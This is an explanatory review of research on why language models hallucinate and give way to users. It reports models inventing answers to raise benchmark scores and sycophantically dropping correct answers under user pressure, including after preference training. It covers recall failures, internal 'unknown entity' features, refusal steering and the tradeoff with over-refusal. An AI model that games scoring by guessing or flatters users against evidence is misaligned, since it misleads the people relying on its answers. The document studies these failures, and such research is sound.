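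More tries would help, but a model still fails to produce some facts it knows. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models with and without reasoning, which is text that a model writes for itself before it answers. The questions were mostly simple and needed no working out, yet reasoning raised the share that a model got right at least once, even when it had up to 100 tries. For Qwen3-32B on one set of questions, the share nearly doubled.

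Part of the benefit of reasoning came from extra computation alone. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This raised accuracy over no reasoning from 20.6 to 26.2 percent on one set of questions and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on another. A single "Let me think." helped less. Real reasoning helped more than filler, mainly because the model generated related facts. The researchers removed any facts that gave the answer away and supplied the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. Most of the benefit remained. Generating facts can also cause errors, since reasoning that contained invented facts more often ended in a wrong answer.

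A much smaller hint can also be enough to get the right answer. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. They counted only answers of two or more tokens, so that the hint was never the whole answer. The hint corrected 40 to 50 percent of errors in 13 of the models, and fewer in the three weakest. A random first token made the models less accurate.

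A first token also gives information. Someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris. To separate guessing from memory, Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer and gave each question both its own first token and its partner's, matching the two tokens by the probability the model had given them. In four models, the continuation was more confident after the correct token on 60 to 67 percent of questions, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. This preference is real but modest, and many of the corrections may still be guesses. Attempts without a hint give stronger evidence that the models knew the answers. Given 16 attempts with written reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B produced at least one right answer on 77 percent of the questions where the hint had corrected its error, and the 70-billion-parameter version did so on 62 percent.

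The label "unknown" therefore depends on how thoroughly someone has tested the model. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) counts knowledge as accessible if the model answers correctly at least once under any paraphrase, instruction or randomness setting that adds no information. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, 62 percent of the questions that a model first got wrong were accessible in this sense, and on 36 percent the model was never right and never expressed doubt. More paraphrases can only move questions from the second group to the first, so the 36 percent is an upper limit on what the models could not access. The labels changed little after about ten paraphrases.

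This standard is far looser than six out of six. Models typically answered a recoverable question correctly on only 13 to 17 percent of its 30 paraphrases, and some of those answers may be luck. The distinction still predicted which errors could be fixed. Methods that use a model's uncertainty to find and correct errors, without access to the paraphrases, corrected about 30 percent of the recoverable errors they detected and 4 percent of the others. The gap resembles the one Simhi and colleagues found with steering, although the two studies defined knowledge differently.

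Few studies of hallucination test whether another wording or setting would fix a model's error. Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in their titles, published at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. About 15 percent concluded that models need outside knowledge, and most of those had not run such a test.

### Failures of retrieval

These hidden facts raise a third possibility: a model may have a fact stored in its weights but fail to recall it in response to a particular prompt, for reasons other than a tendency to be careless or dishonest. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common this is, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models.

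To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the article's text up to just before the last piece of the fact, then asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. They counted the fact as stored if the model succeeded on either task in more than half of the gradable tries. They counted it as known if the model passed four questions about it without the article. If the article stated that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, they would use two questions about where Oasis first played and two about which band first played there.

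By these tests GPT-5 and Gemini 3, among the strongest models in the study, had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts. They failed to recall 26 to 34 percent without reasoning, and 11 to 12 percent even with it. Some of the difference between storage and recall comes from the scoring, since a fact counted as stored with one success out of two but counted as known only with four out of four. The facts came from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in pretraining, so the models may have stored much less of the obscure material found elsewhere.

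Comparisons between facts held to the same standard are more convincing. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5 percent of facts from the most visited pages and 94.5 percent from the least visited, but it recalled 84.6 percent of the stored facts in the first group and only 63.3 percent in the second. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of stored facts when a question followed the order of the original text and 74 percent when it reversed that order. When the models chose from a list of answers, the reversed questions were generally no harder than the others, so the models could recognise answers they failed to produce.

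In models trained to reason, reasoning also recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had stored but could not recall without it, compared with at most about 20 percent of the facts they had not stored. If reasoning mainly improved guessing, the two figures should be closer.

One of the study's results seems to conflict with the experiments on prompts. Calderon and colleagues compared literal and natural phrasings of the same questions in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference. But those tests compared performance over whole sets of questions, while Simhi and colleagues, like Kim and colleagues, followed individual questions. Rewording can correct some answers and spoil others without changing overall performance. The earlier conversation can also change the answer to an individual question. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, took 46 conversations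 in which a small Llama model had accepted a user's false correction. The model answered the same final question correctly in 16 of them with the full conversation in view, and in 42 when a neutral exchange replaced it.

Larger models also fail to use facts that they can recall when asked directly. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 2,925 descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, each with one extra detail that ruled one of them out. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, each at two levels of reasoning, and asked two separate questions about the facts behind the deciding detail. The models chose the wrong scientist 2.5 to 37.2 percent of the time. In 36 to 80 percent of those errors they answered both questions correctly, and in at most 5.5 percent they got both wrong. With the two scientists'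 profiles in the prompt, six of the eight combinations of model and reasoning level made no errors, so the models could evidently compare the facts when given them.

Retrieval failures are easy to mistake for traits because the model can answer correctly under another prompt, and a larger model does not necessarily fail less often. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model had not stored fell from 85 percent at 1 billion parameters to 23 percent at 27 billion, while the share it had stored but could not recall grew. Testing which remedies work is a better way to tell the two apart. Changing the model's disposition, such as by instructing it to be accurate or steering it along a direction for truthfulness, should reduce trait-like errors, while a hint, related facts or more computation should reduce retrieval failures.

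By this standard, most of the errors that Simhi and colleagues produced on questions the model knew how to answer are probably retrieval failures. Demanding accuracy barely reduced them, and steering corrected at most about a fifth. The errors that steering corrected may be trait-like, if random vectors turn out to correct fewer.

An error is harder to classify as a trait or a capability gap when the model could recall the fact by reasoning but answers without reasoning enough. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models do not recall facts as well as they can unless a prompt tells them to think step by step, although they need no such prompt for mathematics. Reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, improved how they search their memory. An error that this kind of training removes is partly a matter of disposition,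 because the fact was already in the model and the training changed how the model looked for it.

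## Made-up answers about things the model does not know

When a model makes up an answer about something it never learned, its lack of knowledge is a capability gap, but its answering anyway may be a disposition. Wrong answers about facts the model has stored are a separate matter.

Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions and lacks the answers to 300 of them. If it answers 80 percent of those 300 anyway, and never guesses right, it invents 240 answers. A developer could change either part, or both:

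| Change | Questions it can't answer | Share answered anyway | Invented answers | Questions it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 80% | 240 | 700 |
| Less willing to answer | 300 | 20% | 60 | 700 |
| More knowledge | 100 | 80% | 80 | 900 |
| Both | 100 | 20% | 20 | 900 |

Making the model less willing to answer removes 180 made-up answers but adds no correct ones. The model may also lose some correct answers. If it declined 5 percent of the questions it knows, it would lose 35. Teaching the model 200 facts removes 160 made-up answers, but it will still make up an answer four times out of five when asked about the 100 facts it lacks.

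### Why models guess

A model learns to imitate text in pretraining, and a sentence about someone's birthday usually contains a date. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors but would be useless at predicting text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that imitation leads to errors even when the training text contains none.

Their proof uses the language model as a classifier. Take a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half of them errors picked at random. Label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors and |V| the number of valid statements. Then:

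error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is how often the model writes an error, and the misclassification rate is how often the labels are wrong. The term δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements labelled valid and how often they occur. Pretraining tends to keep δ small.

Suppose a model has no information about one person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. Its only mistake is rejecting the valid date, but that date makes up half of the mixture, so its misclassification rate is 1/2. Here δ is zero, and the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 percent. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is almost the same.

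Facts like birthdays follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues expect a model's error rate on such facts, right after pretraining, to be at least the share of them that appear only once in its training text. If 20 percent of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20 percent of all birthdays wrong.

Post-training could teach the model to decline instead. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests that developers use discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers the score. Even a wild guess at a birthday gains 1/365 of a point on average. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined score this way. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit for "I don't know", but possibly less than for a fair answer that contains made-up details.

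They propose taking away points for errors. If a wrong answer costs c points and the model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p)c

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points, and declining to answer scores zero. A model with probability p of being right then scores better on average by answering when p − c(1 − p) > 0, which means p/(1 − p) > c. If c = t/(1 − t), the condition becomes p > t, so test designers can set any confidence threshold t by choosing the penalty. A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 requires 3 (the paper by Kalai and colleagues gives 2 by mistake), and 0.9 requires 9. With a penalty of 9, a wild guess at someone's birthday loses about nine points on average. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream tests to state the threshold in the question, so that one model can do well at every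 threshold by adjusting when it answers.

The mathematics shows which strategy earns the best score, but not how much of the guessing in real chatbots comes from developers trying to raise their scores. Developers all face much the same benchmarks, yet their models differ widely in how often they decline to answer, so other choices in training must matter too.

A single instruction can change how often a model declines to answer. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, gave three older OpenAI models 100 questions with no supporting text, and none declined any. When told to abstain if the evidence was insufficient, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini declined all 100 questions and GPT-3.5-turbo declined 62. The models may well have known many of the answers, so this tests obedience more than judgement. In a separate test of 50 questions, the same instruction cut GPT-4o's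 unsupported answers from 30 percent to none, but the model also declined one of the ten questions that the supplied text did answer.

To decline the right questions, a model needs both the willingness to decline and some internal sign of what it doesn't know. If it lacks that sign, answering anyway is partly a capability gap.

### Known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a sign in the small open model Gemma 2 2B. They asked it about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. With a sparse autoencoder, they found one feature that was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones. The second feature responded to the made-up player Wilson Brown, the misspelling "Michael Joordan"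 and a made-up Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine".

The researchers found both features in the model before post-training, but the features also affected the chatbot version. When the researchers turned up the unknown-name feature, the chatbot declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. It declined far fewer when they removed that feature's direction from its weights. Turning up the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, though in one example it made the chatbot invent facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Post-training seems to have linked refusal to a feature the model already had for names it doesn't know.

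Turning up the unknown-name feature made the model more likely to refuse and also reduced how much later attention heads drew on the name. Those heads normally retrieve facts about the name, so a refusal produced this way may reflect weaker recall as well as greater caution.

Anthropic's researchers traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku and published the work on the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2025. In a chat, features that represent being unable to answer are active by default. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for familiar names and known answers suppress the default ones, and the model answers "Basketball". The name Michael Batkin doesn't trigger this suppression, so the model apologises and declines to answer. When it was simply continuing text outside the chat format, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball".

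To test this account, the researchers turned up the known-answer features on the Batkin question, and the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they turned those features down on the Jordan question, the model sometimes gave uncertain replies such as "Underspecified".

The mechanism also explains an error that occurred without any intervention. When someone asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Karpathy's name activated some of the known-answer features, though more weakly than Jordan's did. Turning those features down far enough made the model decline.

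The model recognised Karpathy's name, but nothing in the mechanism detected that the model lacked the particular fact, so the error was more than a willingness to bluff. To tell more accurately which facts about Karpathy it has learned, the model would need a new skill. Making it more cautious in general would also prevent the error, but it would then fail to give some correct answers about other famous people.

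The Transformer Circuits Thread article concludes that the researchers found only part of the mechanism. Turning up the unknown-name features did not make the model decline the Jordan question, and the other interventions worked only at strengths well above the features' normal activity.

### Detection without control

A model can also answer a question about an invented name despite a clear internal sign that the name is invented. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked the chatbot version of Gemma 2 2B questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?". The model made up answers to about 70 percent of the questions about things that don't exist. Yet from the fifth layer onwards, a linear probe separated invented names from real ones perfectly.

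The researchers then asked whether a direction that detects invented names also controls how the model responds to them. They made one detection direction from the usual difference of mean activations. They made another from the model's output weights, in which every token has a direction that makes the model more likely to write it. For this one, they took the average direction of cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" and subtracted the average direction of confident ones such as "The". They made a refusal direction in the same way, subtracting the average for words such as "Yes" from the average for words such as "No" and "cannot".

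The mean-difference direction detected invented names perfectly, but steering along it made the model decline less and invent more. Turning up a single sparse autoencoder feature for unrecognised names, by up to 50 times, produced no extra refusals. However, the direction made from cautious openings cut inventions from about 70 to about 40 percent and did not make the model decline any of 50 questions about real things.

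Neither detection direction pointed the same way as the refusal direction. On a scale where 1 would mean the same direction, the similarity was −0.06 for the mean difference and 0.12 for the cautious openings. The similarity between two unrelated directions in this model would typically be about 0.02 above or below zero. For the cautious openings, the similarity was between 0.12 and 0.20 in all four models the researchers compared, but some of it may come from the word lists, since both contrast "I" with "The".

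Galeone and colleagues explain the split by how the model turns its last activations into words. Near the end of its computation on the Norlandia question, the model's strongest candidate for the next token was "Nor", the start of the name. The part of the activation unrelated to detection, which mostly served to copy the name, was typically about 12 times as large as the detection part. When the researchers removed the detection part, the prediction hardly changed. This may be why the sign of ignorance has so little effect on the output. It doesn't explain why the model invents answers, because copying dominated even more strongly for real names.

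As a partial fix, the researchers rotated the cautious-openings direction, D, towards refusal:

d(θ) = cos θ · D + sin θ · R

Here R is the refusal direction without the part it shares with D. An angle of 15 degrees gives 0.97 of D and 0.26 of R. The researchers steered the model with this mixture on 115 new questions. Refusals rose from 40 to 73 percent for obviously invented names, and from 13 to 60 percent for subtler inventions such as the "Treaty of Valmora". On the 55 questions about real things, it gave one new wrong response.

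The rotation may have contributed little. On the stress test, the researchers compared it only with no steering. In an earlier trial on 20 invented names, the model declined 60 percent of the time without steering, 85 percent with D alone, 90 percent at 15 degrees and 80 percent with R alone. The steered results differ by only one or two questions. D was also a poor example of a pure detection direction, because the researchers made it from words that often begin a refusal. The mean-difference direction is better evidence that detection and control can separate, because it detected perfectly but steered the wrong way.

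That result seems to conflict with the near-total refusal that Ferrando and colleagues produced in the same small model, but the two teams intervened at different points. Ferrando and colleagues chose a feature that worked across four kinds of name, found their best features in the middle layers, and steered with a push about twice as large as the activation itself. Galeone and colleagues found their feature in layer 22 of 26, which leaves few layers for it to affect the answer. A signal that the model doesn't know something may have to come early, or be very strong, to change what the model writes.

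The perfect detection score also comes from names like Norlandia, which look invented. A model may not detect that a treaty with a plausible name is made up, and in that case it fails to decline because it does not recognize the invention.

Differences between the models support a role for disposition. Llama-3.2-1B declined every question about invented names, Qwen-2.5-1.5B declined about 40 percent, and Gemma 2 2B declined fewer. Yet the detection and refusal directions were nearly perpendicular in all three. In small tests with 15 invented and 15 real names, steering made Llama invent answers to 80 percent of the questions about invented names and made Qwen decline 93 percent. Neither model got worse on the real names. Steering hardly worked on Gemma 2 9B, the largest model in the study, so it may not work on the far larger models that most people use.

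### Some questions produce more inventions than others

*Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that how often a model invents an answer varies widely with the kind of fact requested, which suggests that invention does not come only from a general willingness to answer. The paper's test, SyntHal, covers 15 relations, such as the one between a company and its chief executive, with 200 made-up subjects for each. No model should know anything about these subjects, so any definite answer counts as an invention. Made-up subjects seem to be a fair stand-in for obscure real ones, since *PhantomBench* (2026) found that models treat nonexistent concepts much as they treat rare ones.

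Lu and colleagues expected more inventions for relations that a model represents in a simple, linear way. For real subjects, they looked for one formula per relation that turns the activation for a subject, s, into the activation for the right answer, o:

predicted o = W·s + b

W is a grid of numbers that stretches and rotates the activation, and b shifts it. The researchers fitted both on three quarters of the real examples and tested them on the rest. A relation's linearity score is the similarity in direction between the formula's prediction and the right answer's activation, minus the similarity between the subject's activation and the answer's. If the subject's activation is (1, 0), the answer's is (0, 1) and the formula predicts (0.6, 0.8), the similarity rises from 0 to 0.8, so this example scores 0.8.

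The relation between a landmark and its country scored 0.94 for linearity, and one model placed the imaginary Tedoso Hall in the United States. The relation between a star and its constellation scored 0.92, and a model put the imaginary Bolo-03459 in Scorpius. The relation between a company and its chief executive scored only 0.62. Across the 15 relations, the correlation between linearity and how often the model made up an answer was between 0.58 and 0.84 in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It was 0.90 in a model with 24 billion parameters and 0.58 in one with 123 billion.

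One possible reason is that a linear relation makes it easy for the model to produce an answer of the right kind, even for a subject it has never encountered. For a landmark's country, the formula leads to the part of the activation space where countries lie, whereas naming the head of an unfamiliar company takes information about that company. Consistent with this, models' wrong answers about real subjects were more often plausible when the relation was linear. The models were also more accurate on linear relations when they answered, so the same structure may help them both recall facts and make up plausible answers.

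Lu and colleagues did not intervene on the models, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. Linear relations may also tend to have fewer possible answers, which makes guessing easier whatever the model's internal structure. The researchers' checks suggest that linearity predicts made-up answers even after accounting for this, but they could not fully separate the two effects. Either way, the results are evidence against treating the share of unknown questions that a model answers as one fixed trait. In the opening example, an average of 80 percent could combine 95 percent for countries and 50 percent for chief executives.

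### How often current models decline

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) uses difficult factual questions from many fields to measure the two parts of the failure separately. Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is how often it gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one. The main index subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, which is the scheme of Kalai and colleagues with a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer.

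When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, even the best models scored barely above zero, meaning they were wrong almost as often as they were right. Claude 4.1 Opus came first because of its low hallucination rate, while the OpenAI and xAI models near the top ranked high mostly because of their accuracy. In later results from Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67 percent and an index of 43. In the company's newest results, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest scores on both measures, with an accuracy of 79 percent and an index of 67.

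These figures allow a rough estimate of how much each part contributed to the improvement. Fable 5.1 must have given wrong answers to about 24 percent of all questions (67 minus 43), or 73 percent of the 33 percent that it didn't get right. Fable 5.2 gave wrong answers to about 12 percent, or 57 percent of the 21 percent that it didn't get right. At the older model's rate of 73 percent, it would have been wrong on about 15 percent of all questions. So of the 12-point fall in wrong answers, about nine points came from knowing more and three from answering less readily. When the most knowledgeable model on the list doesn't have the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time.

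MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate in the earlier results, 1 percent. A model with little knowledge can therefore still decline reliably. But a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, so the figure alone doesn't show that MiniCPM5-1B can distinguish the questions it can answer correctly from those it can't.

Differences between developers are large. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) put 3,000 questions to 14 models in August 2026, with reasoning switched off. The questions were split equally among invented things, events after the models' training, real but very obscure facts, and details blacked out of a supplied document. The share of questions on which a model declined or hedged ranged from 28 percent for GPT-4o mini to 86 percent for Claude 4.5 Haiku. When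 the researchers restored the blacked-out details, almost all the models' answers were right, so poor reading doesn't explain the range. A check against human judges showed that automatic scoring exaggerated the differences somewhat.

Newer models sometimes declined or hedged less often than older ones. GPT-5.4-mini did so on 28 percent of the questions, compared with 38 percent for GPT-4o. Claude 5 Sonnet did so on 74 percent, compared with 86 percent for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. This was partly because Claude 5 Sonnet gave plain correct answers to more of the questions, about 10 percent compared with 3 percent. But it also gave plain wrong answers to more of them, 16 percent compared with 11 percent.

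Models that were good at declining to answer questions about invented things were also good at declining on recent events and obscure facts, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.95, as expected if declining were a single disposition. Scores on the blacked-out documents, however, showed no clear link to the other three. Claude 4 Sonnet came first of the 14 models on invented things and eleventh on the documents, while Amazon's Nova Pro came tenth on invented things and first on the documents. Fourteen models are too few to rule out a moderate link, but training a model to admit that it has never heard of something may not teach it to admit that a document leaves something out.

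## Giving way to a user who is wrong

A model can give a correct answer and then drop it because the user disagrees. It can also give a wrong answer from the start because the user suggested it. Both are forms of *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with, giving way to or praising a user beyond what the evidence supports.

A model is easier to sway when it only slightly favours the right answer, and how strongly it favours an answer depends partly on what it has learned. Giving way can therefore reflect a capability gap, even though it looks like a trait because the model has often just given the right answer. Most studies count how often a model changes its answer, which doesn't separate how strongly it favoured that answer from how much the user influenced it.

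### Firmness and push

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They tested 13 checkpoints (saved copies of models at different stages of training) from five lineages with 7 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Each lineage runs from a base model, which has had only pretraining, to the version its developers released. The questions came from four multiple-choice collections, including MMLU.

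The researchers read the probability of each answer letter twice, first with the question alone and then with a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" in front of it. To study sycophancy, they used questions the model got right on its own and suggestions that named a wrong option. They then calculated:

firmness = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

remaining lead = log p′(own answer) − log p′(suggested answer)

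push = firmness − remaining lead

Here p is a probability without the suggestion and p′ is a probability with it. These differences are log-odds, so a firmness of 1 means the model's own answer is about 2.7 times as likely as the suggested one, and a firmness of 3 means it is about 20 times as likely.

If the model switches to the suggested answer, that answer must now be at least as likely as the original one, so the original's remaining lead is zero or negative. The push is the firmness minus this lead, so it must be at least as large as the firmness. A push that large doesn't always make the model switch to the suggestion, because a third answer can be more likely than both.

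Suppose two models each answer five questions with two options, and a user's suggestion pushes both models by exactly 2 on every question:

| | Firmness | Remaining lead | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 3, 5 | −1.5, −1, −0.5, 1, 3 | 3 of 5 |
| Model B | 1.5, 4, 6, 8, 12 | −0.5, 2, 4, 6, 10 | 1 of 5 |

The user's push is equally strong for both models, but model A changes its answer 60 percent of the time and model B only 20 percent. On a question with a firmness of 1, the push lowers the probability of the model's own answer from 73 to 27 percent. With a firmness of 4, the probability falls only from 98 to 88 percent, so the answer stays the same.

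Post-training makes real models more like model B. It multiplied the typical lead by 2 to 20, depending on the lineage and the questions, but raised accuracy by only a few points on most of the collections. When a suggestion came with the question, the released models flipped less often than their base versions, although the suggestion shifted them at least as much. A low flip rate may therefore mean just that a model is very confident. Large leads also make a model less likely to give up a wrong answer when the user is right.

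A model is probably firmer on topics it has learned well, because it should hardly prefer one option over another on a topic it has barely learned. But firmness is a poor guide to knowledge when we compare different models. The base version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters had a typical lead of 3.5, compared with 5.0 for the released version with 8 billion, and base versions of Qwen2.5 gained little firmness between 7 and 72 billion parameters.

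### Deference to a claim in the prompt

Every base model moved towards whatever option the sentence named. Yao and colleagues varied the sentence in 40 ways, changing who made the claim, how reliable they were and how forcefully they spoke. They compared ten pairs of sentences, such as a professor's claim and the same claim from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". In 196 of 200 comparisons across the lineages and question collections, the sentence that moved the base model more also moved its released descendant more. Models therefore learn this ranking of sources in pretraining, before anyone trains them to please a user.

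The ranking only partly follows credibility. A user who insisted on an answer swayed the models more than a professor who stated it, though insisting adds no evidence. Much of the effect also came from just mentioning a letter. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't indicate which answer is correct, but on MMLU it had at least half the effect of the professor's statement. In base models, the unreliable stranger had about the same effect as this bare mention, and the professor added only about one unit of log-odds beyond that.

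Post-training widened these differences in some lineages. The released OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models gave the professor and the user between two and four units more than a bare mention, while the Llama lineage stayed close to its base model. Larger models gave more weight to the professor relative to the user, and released Qwen2.5 models with 14 billion parameters or more heavily discounted the unreliable stranger in chat. Judging whom to believe may therefore be partly a skill, and a small model that trusts the wrong person may have a capability gap as well as a disposition to agree.

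### Dropping an answer in conversation

Yao and colleagues also replied to the models' answers. When the reply was "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers. On MMLU, they dropped at most 20 percent of their correct answers at almost every level of firmness, and almost none of the firmest fifth. The main exception was the Qwen2.5 base model on answers it held loosely. The released models dropped more than half of their loosely held correct answers and between 6 and 52 percent of the firmest fifth. Every post-trained checkpoint gave way more often than its base model at the same firmness.

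Naming an alternative had a much stronger effect. Adding "I think the answer is B" to the question flipped between 12 and 52 percent of the post-trained models' correct answers, and sending the same sentence after the model had answered flipped between 61 and 100 percent. All of OLMo 2's firmest answers flipped at every stage of post-training, as did nearly all of those from the released Llama and Mistral models.

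A strong preference for the right answer did almost nothing to stop these models from flipping. A flip requires a shift at least as large as that preference, so the sentence must have shifted the models much more in conversation than it did beside the question. The user supplied no new facts, and the model had strongly preferred the right answer a moment earlier. A disposition to comply when a user disagrees can explain these flips, but a lack of knowledge can't.

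Qwen2.5 behaved differently. Its released version gave up almost all of its loosely held answers but only about a quarter of its firmest ones, and its base version gave up more of the firmest ones. Post-training can therefore make a model more resistant to giving up the answers it is surest of. Base models also gave way when the user named an alternative answer. The Llama base model gave up about half of its answers, however firmly it held them. The comparison between base and released models includes only three base models, because OLMo 2's base model stopped answering with a letter in the second turn. It also covers only single-letter answers given without reasoning.

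In much larger models, too, the tendency to follow a stated opinion is largely separate from the tendency to give way to a bare objection. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed conversations about moral questions with and without one line of pressure. Stating the opposite opinion changed Claude Sonnet 5's verdict in an extra 25.5 percent of replays, and a mild objection did so in an extra 4 percent. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the objection had the larger effect, at 21.7 percent compared with 13.1 percent for the opinion. Across ten models, a model's rank on one kind of pressure was almost unrelated to its rank on the other.

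Certainty helped these models resist pressure more than it helped most of the small ones. The effect of pressure was nearly 40 percentage points larger where a model's own answers varied between attempts than where all 21 attempts agreed. But even when all 21 agreed, the opposing opinion changed Sonnet 5's verdict in an extra 17.5 percent of replays.

### Where in training it arises

Other studies disagree about which stage of training makes models give way. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute this to post-training in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. They added seven kinds of misleading cue to questions, including a user's suggestion, wrong worked examples and an invented earlier answer. The Llama 3.1 base model switched 11 times from a right answer to the one the cue favoured, and the released version did so about 5,950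 times. In four of the five model families they tested, the base model's count was less than 4 percent of the released model's.

Yao and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement between studies to the use of flip rates, which don't separate how firmly a model holds its answer from how strongly it is pushed to change it. That can't explain this result, because greater firmness should make the released models flip less. Part of the difference may come from the cues, most of which were not user suggestions. It may also come from Gupta and colleagues' comparison of raw counts, because a base model that gets fewer questions right without a cue has fewer right answers to lose. Their probes of the base models' activations detected a user's suggestion more clearly than the other cues, which fits the view that some deference comes from pretraining.

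In the fifth family, Qwen2.5, the base model flipped more often than the released one. Its developers had used earlier chat models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it, so the base model may have picked up a chatbot's habits before post-training. Gupta and colleagues could not test this explanation.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, found a similar blurring of training stages across 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. They gave each model a short moral story and wrote the model's first verdict themselves, so that every checkpoint had the same answer to defend. To isolate the effect of pressure, they subtracted how often the model changed its verdict after a neutral remark. In most lineages, both deference and giving way in conversation appeared before post-training. In OLMo 3 7B, the effect of an opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59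 percentage points within 2,000 training steps, when the developers added instruction-following examples late in pretraining. In Apertus 8B, it stayed low until post-training.

This conflicts less with Yao and colleagues' finding than it seems to. A model may be more likely to abandon a verdict that someone else wrote for it than an answer of its own. Near the end of OLMo 3's main pretraining stage, for example, the model abandoned the supplied verdict 46 percent of the time after the neutral remark alone. An opposing opinion also names an alternative, and naming an alternative swayed one of Yao and colleagues' base models too.

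Post-training did more to determine which questions a model gave way on. In one story, the narrator bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly peanut allergy. Two chatbots built on the same Llama 3.1 base model gave verdicts on this story. When the user disagreed, the chance of a model abandoning its verdict rose from 12 to 94 percent in Hermes 3, and from 49 to 60 percent in Meta's own chatbot. Both models share whatever facts and moral examples the base model learned, so the difference must come mostly from post-training.

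In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) report the clearest experiment on how post-training creates the habit. They asked each model 1,000 MMLU questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then challenged the answers in 11 different ways. OLMo 3 7B gave up 12 percent of its answers after training on example answers, and 32 percent after the next stage, direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one.

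The preference pairs contained no obvious sycophancy. Only 4 percent came from conversations with more than one turn, and a search found 11 examples in which the user corrected a fact, none of which showed a model wrongly giving way. But for half of the data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote all the preferred answers and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote all the rejected ones. The large model gave way to users 22.5 times as often as the tiny one. DPO trains a model to answer more like the large model and less like the tiny one, and that apparently includes tendencies the answers don't visibly show.

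To test this, the researchers trained 15 versions of the model with different pairs of teachers. The student's rate of giving way rose with ln(s₁/s₂), where s₁ is the rate for the teacher of the preferred answers and s₂ is the rate for the other teacher. This log ratio accounted for 76 percent of the variation in the student's rate. A student trained on the Qwen pairs alone gave way 35 percent of the time. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the tiny model's answers were preferred, the rate was 0.6 percent.

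Because every model knew all 1,000 answers, missing knowledge can't explain the difference between 35 and 0.6 percent. This is strong evidence of a trait-like failure, although some of the change may come from how strongly the models held their answers, which the study did not measure.

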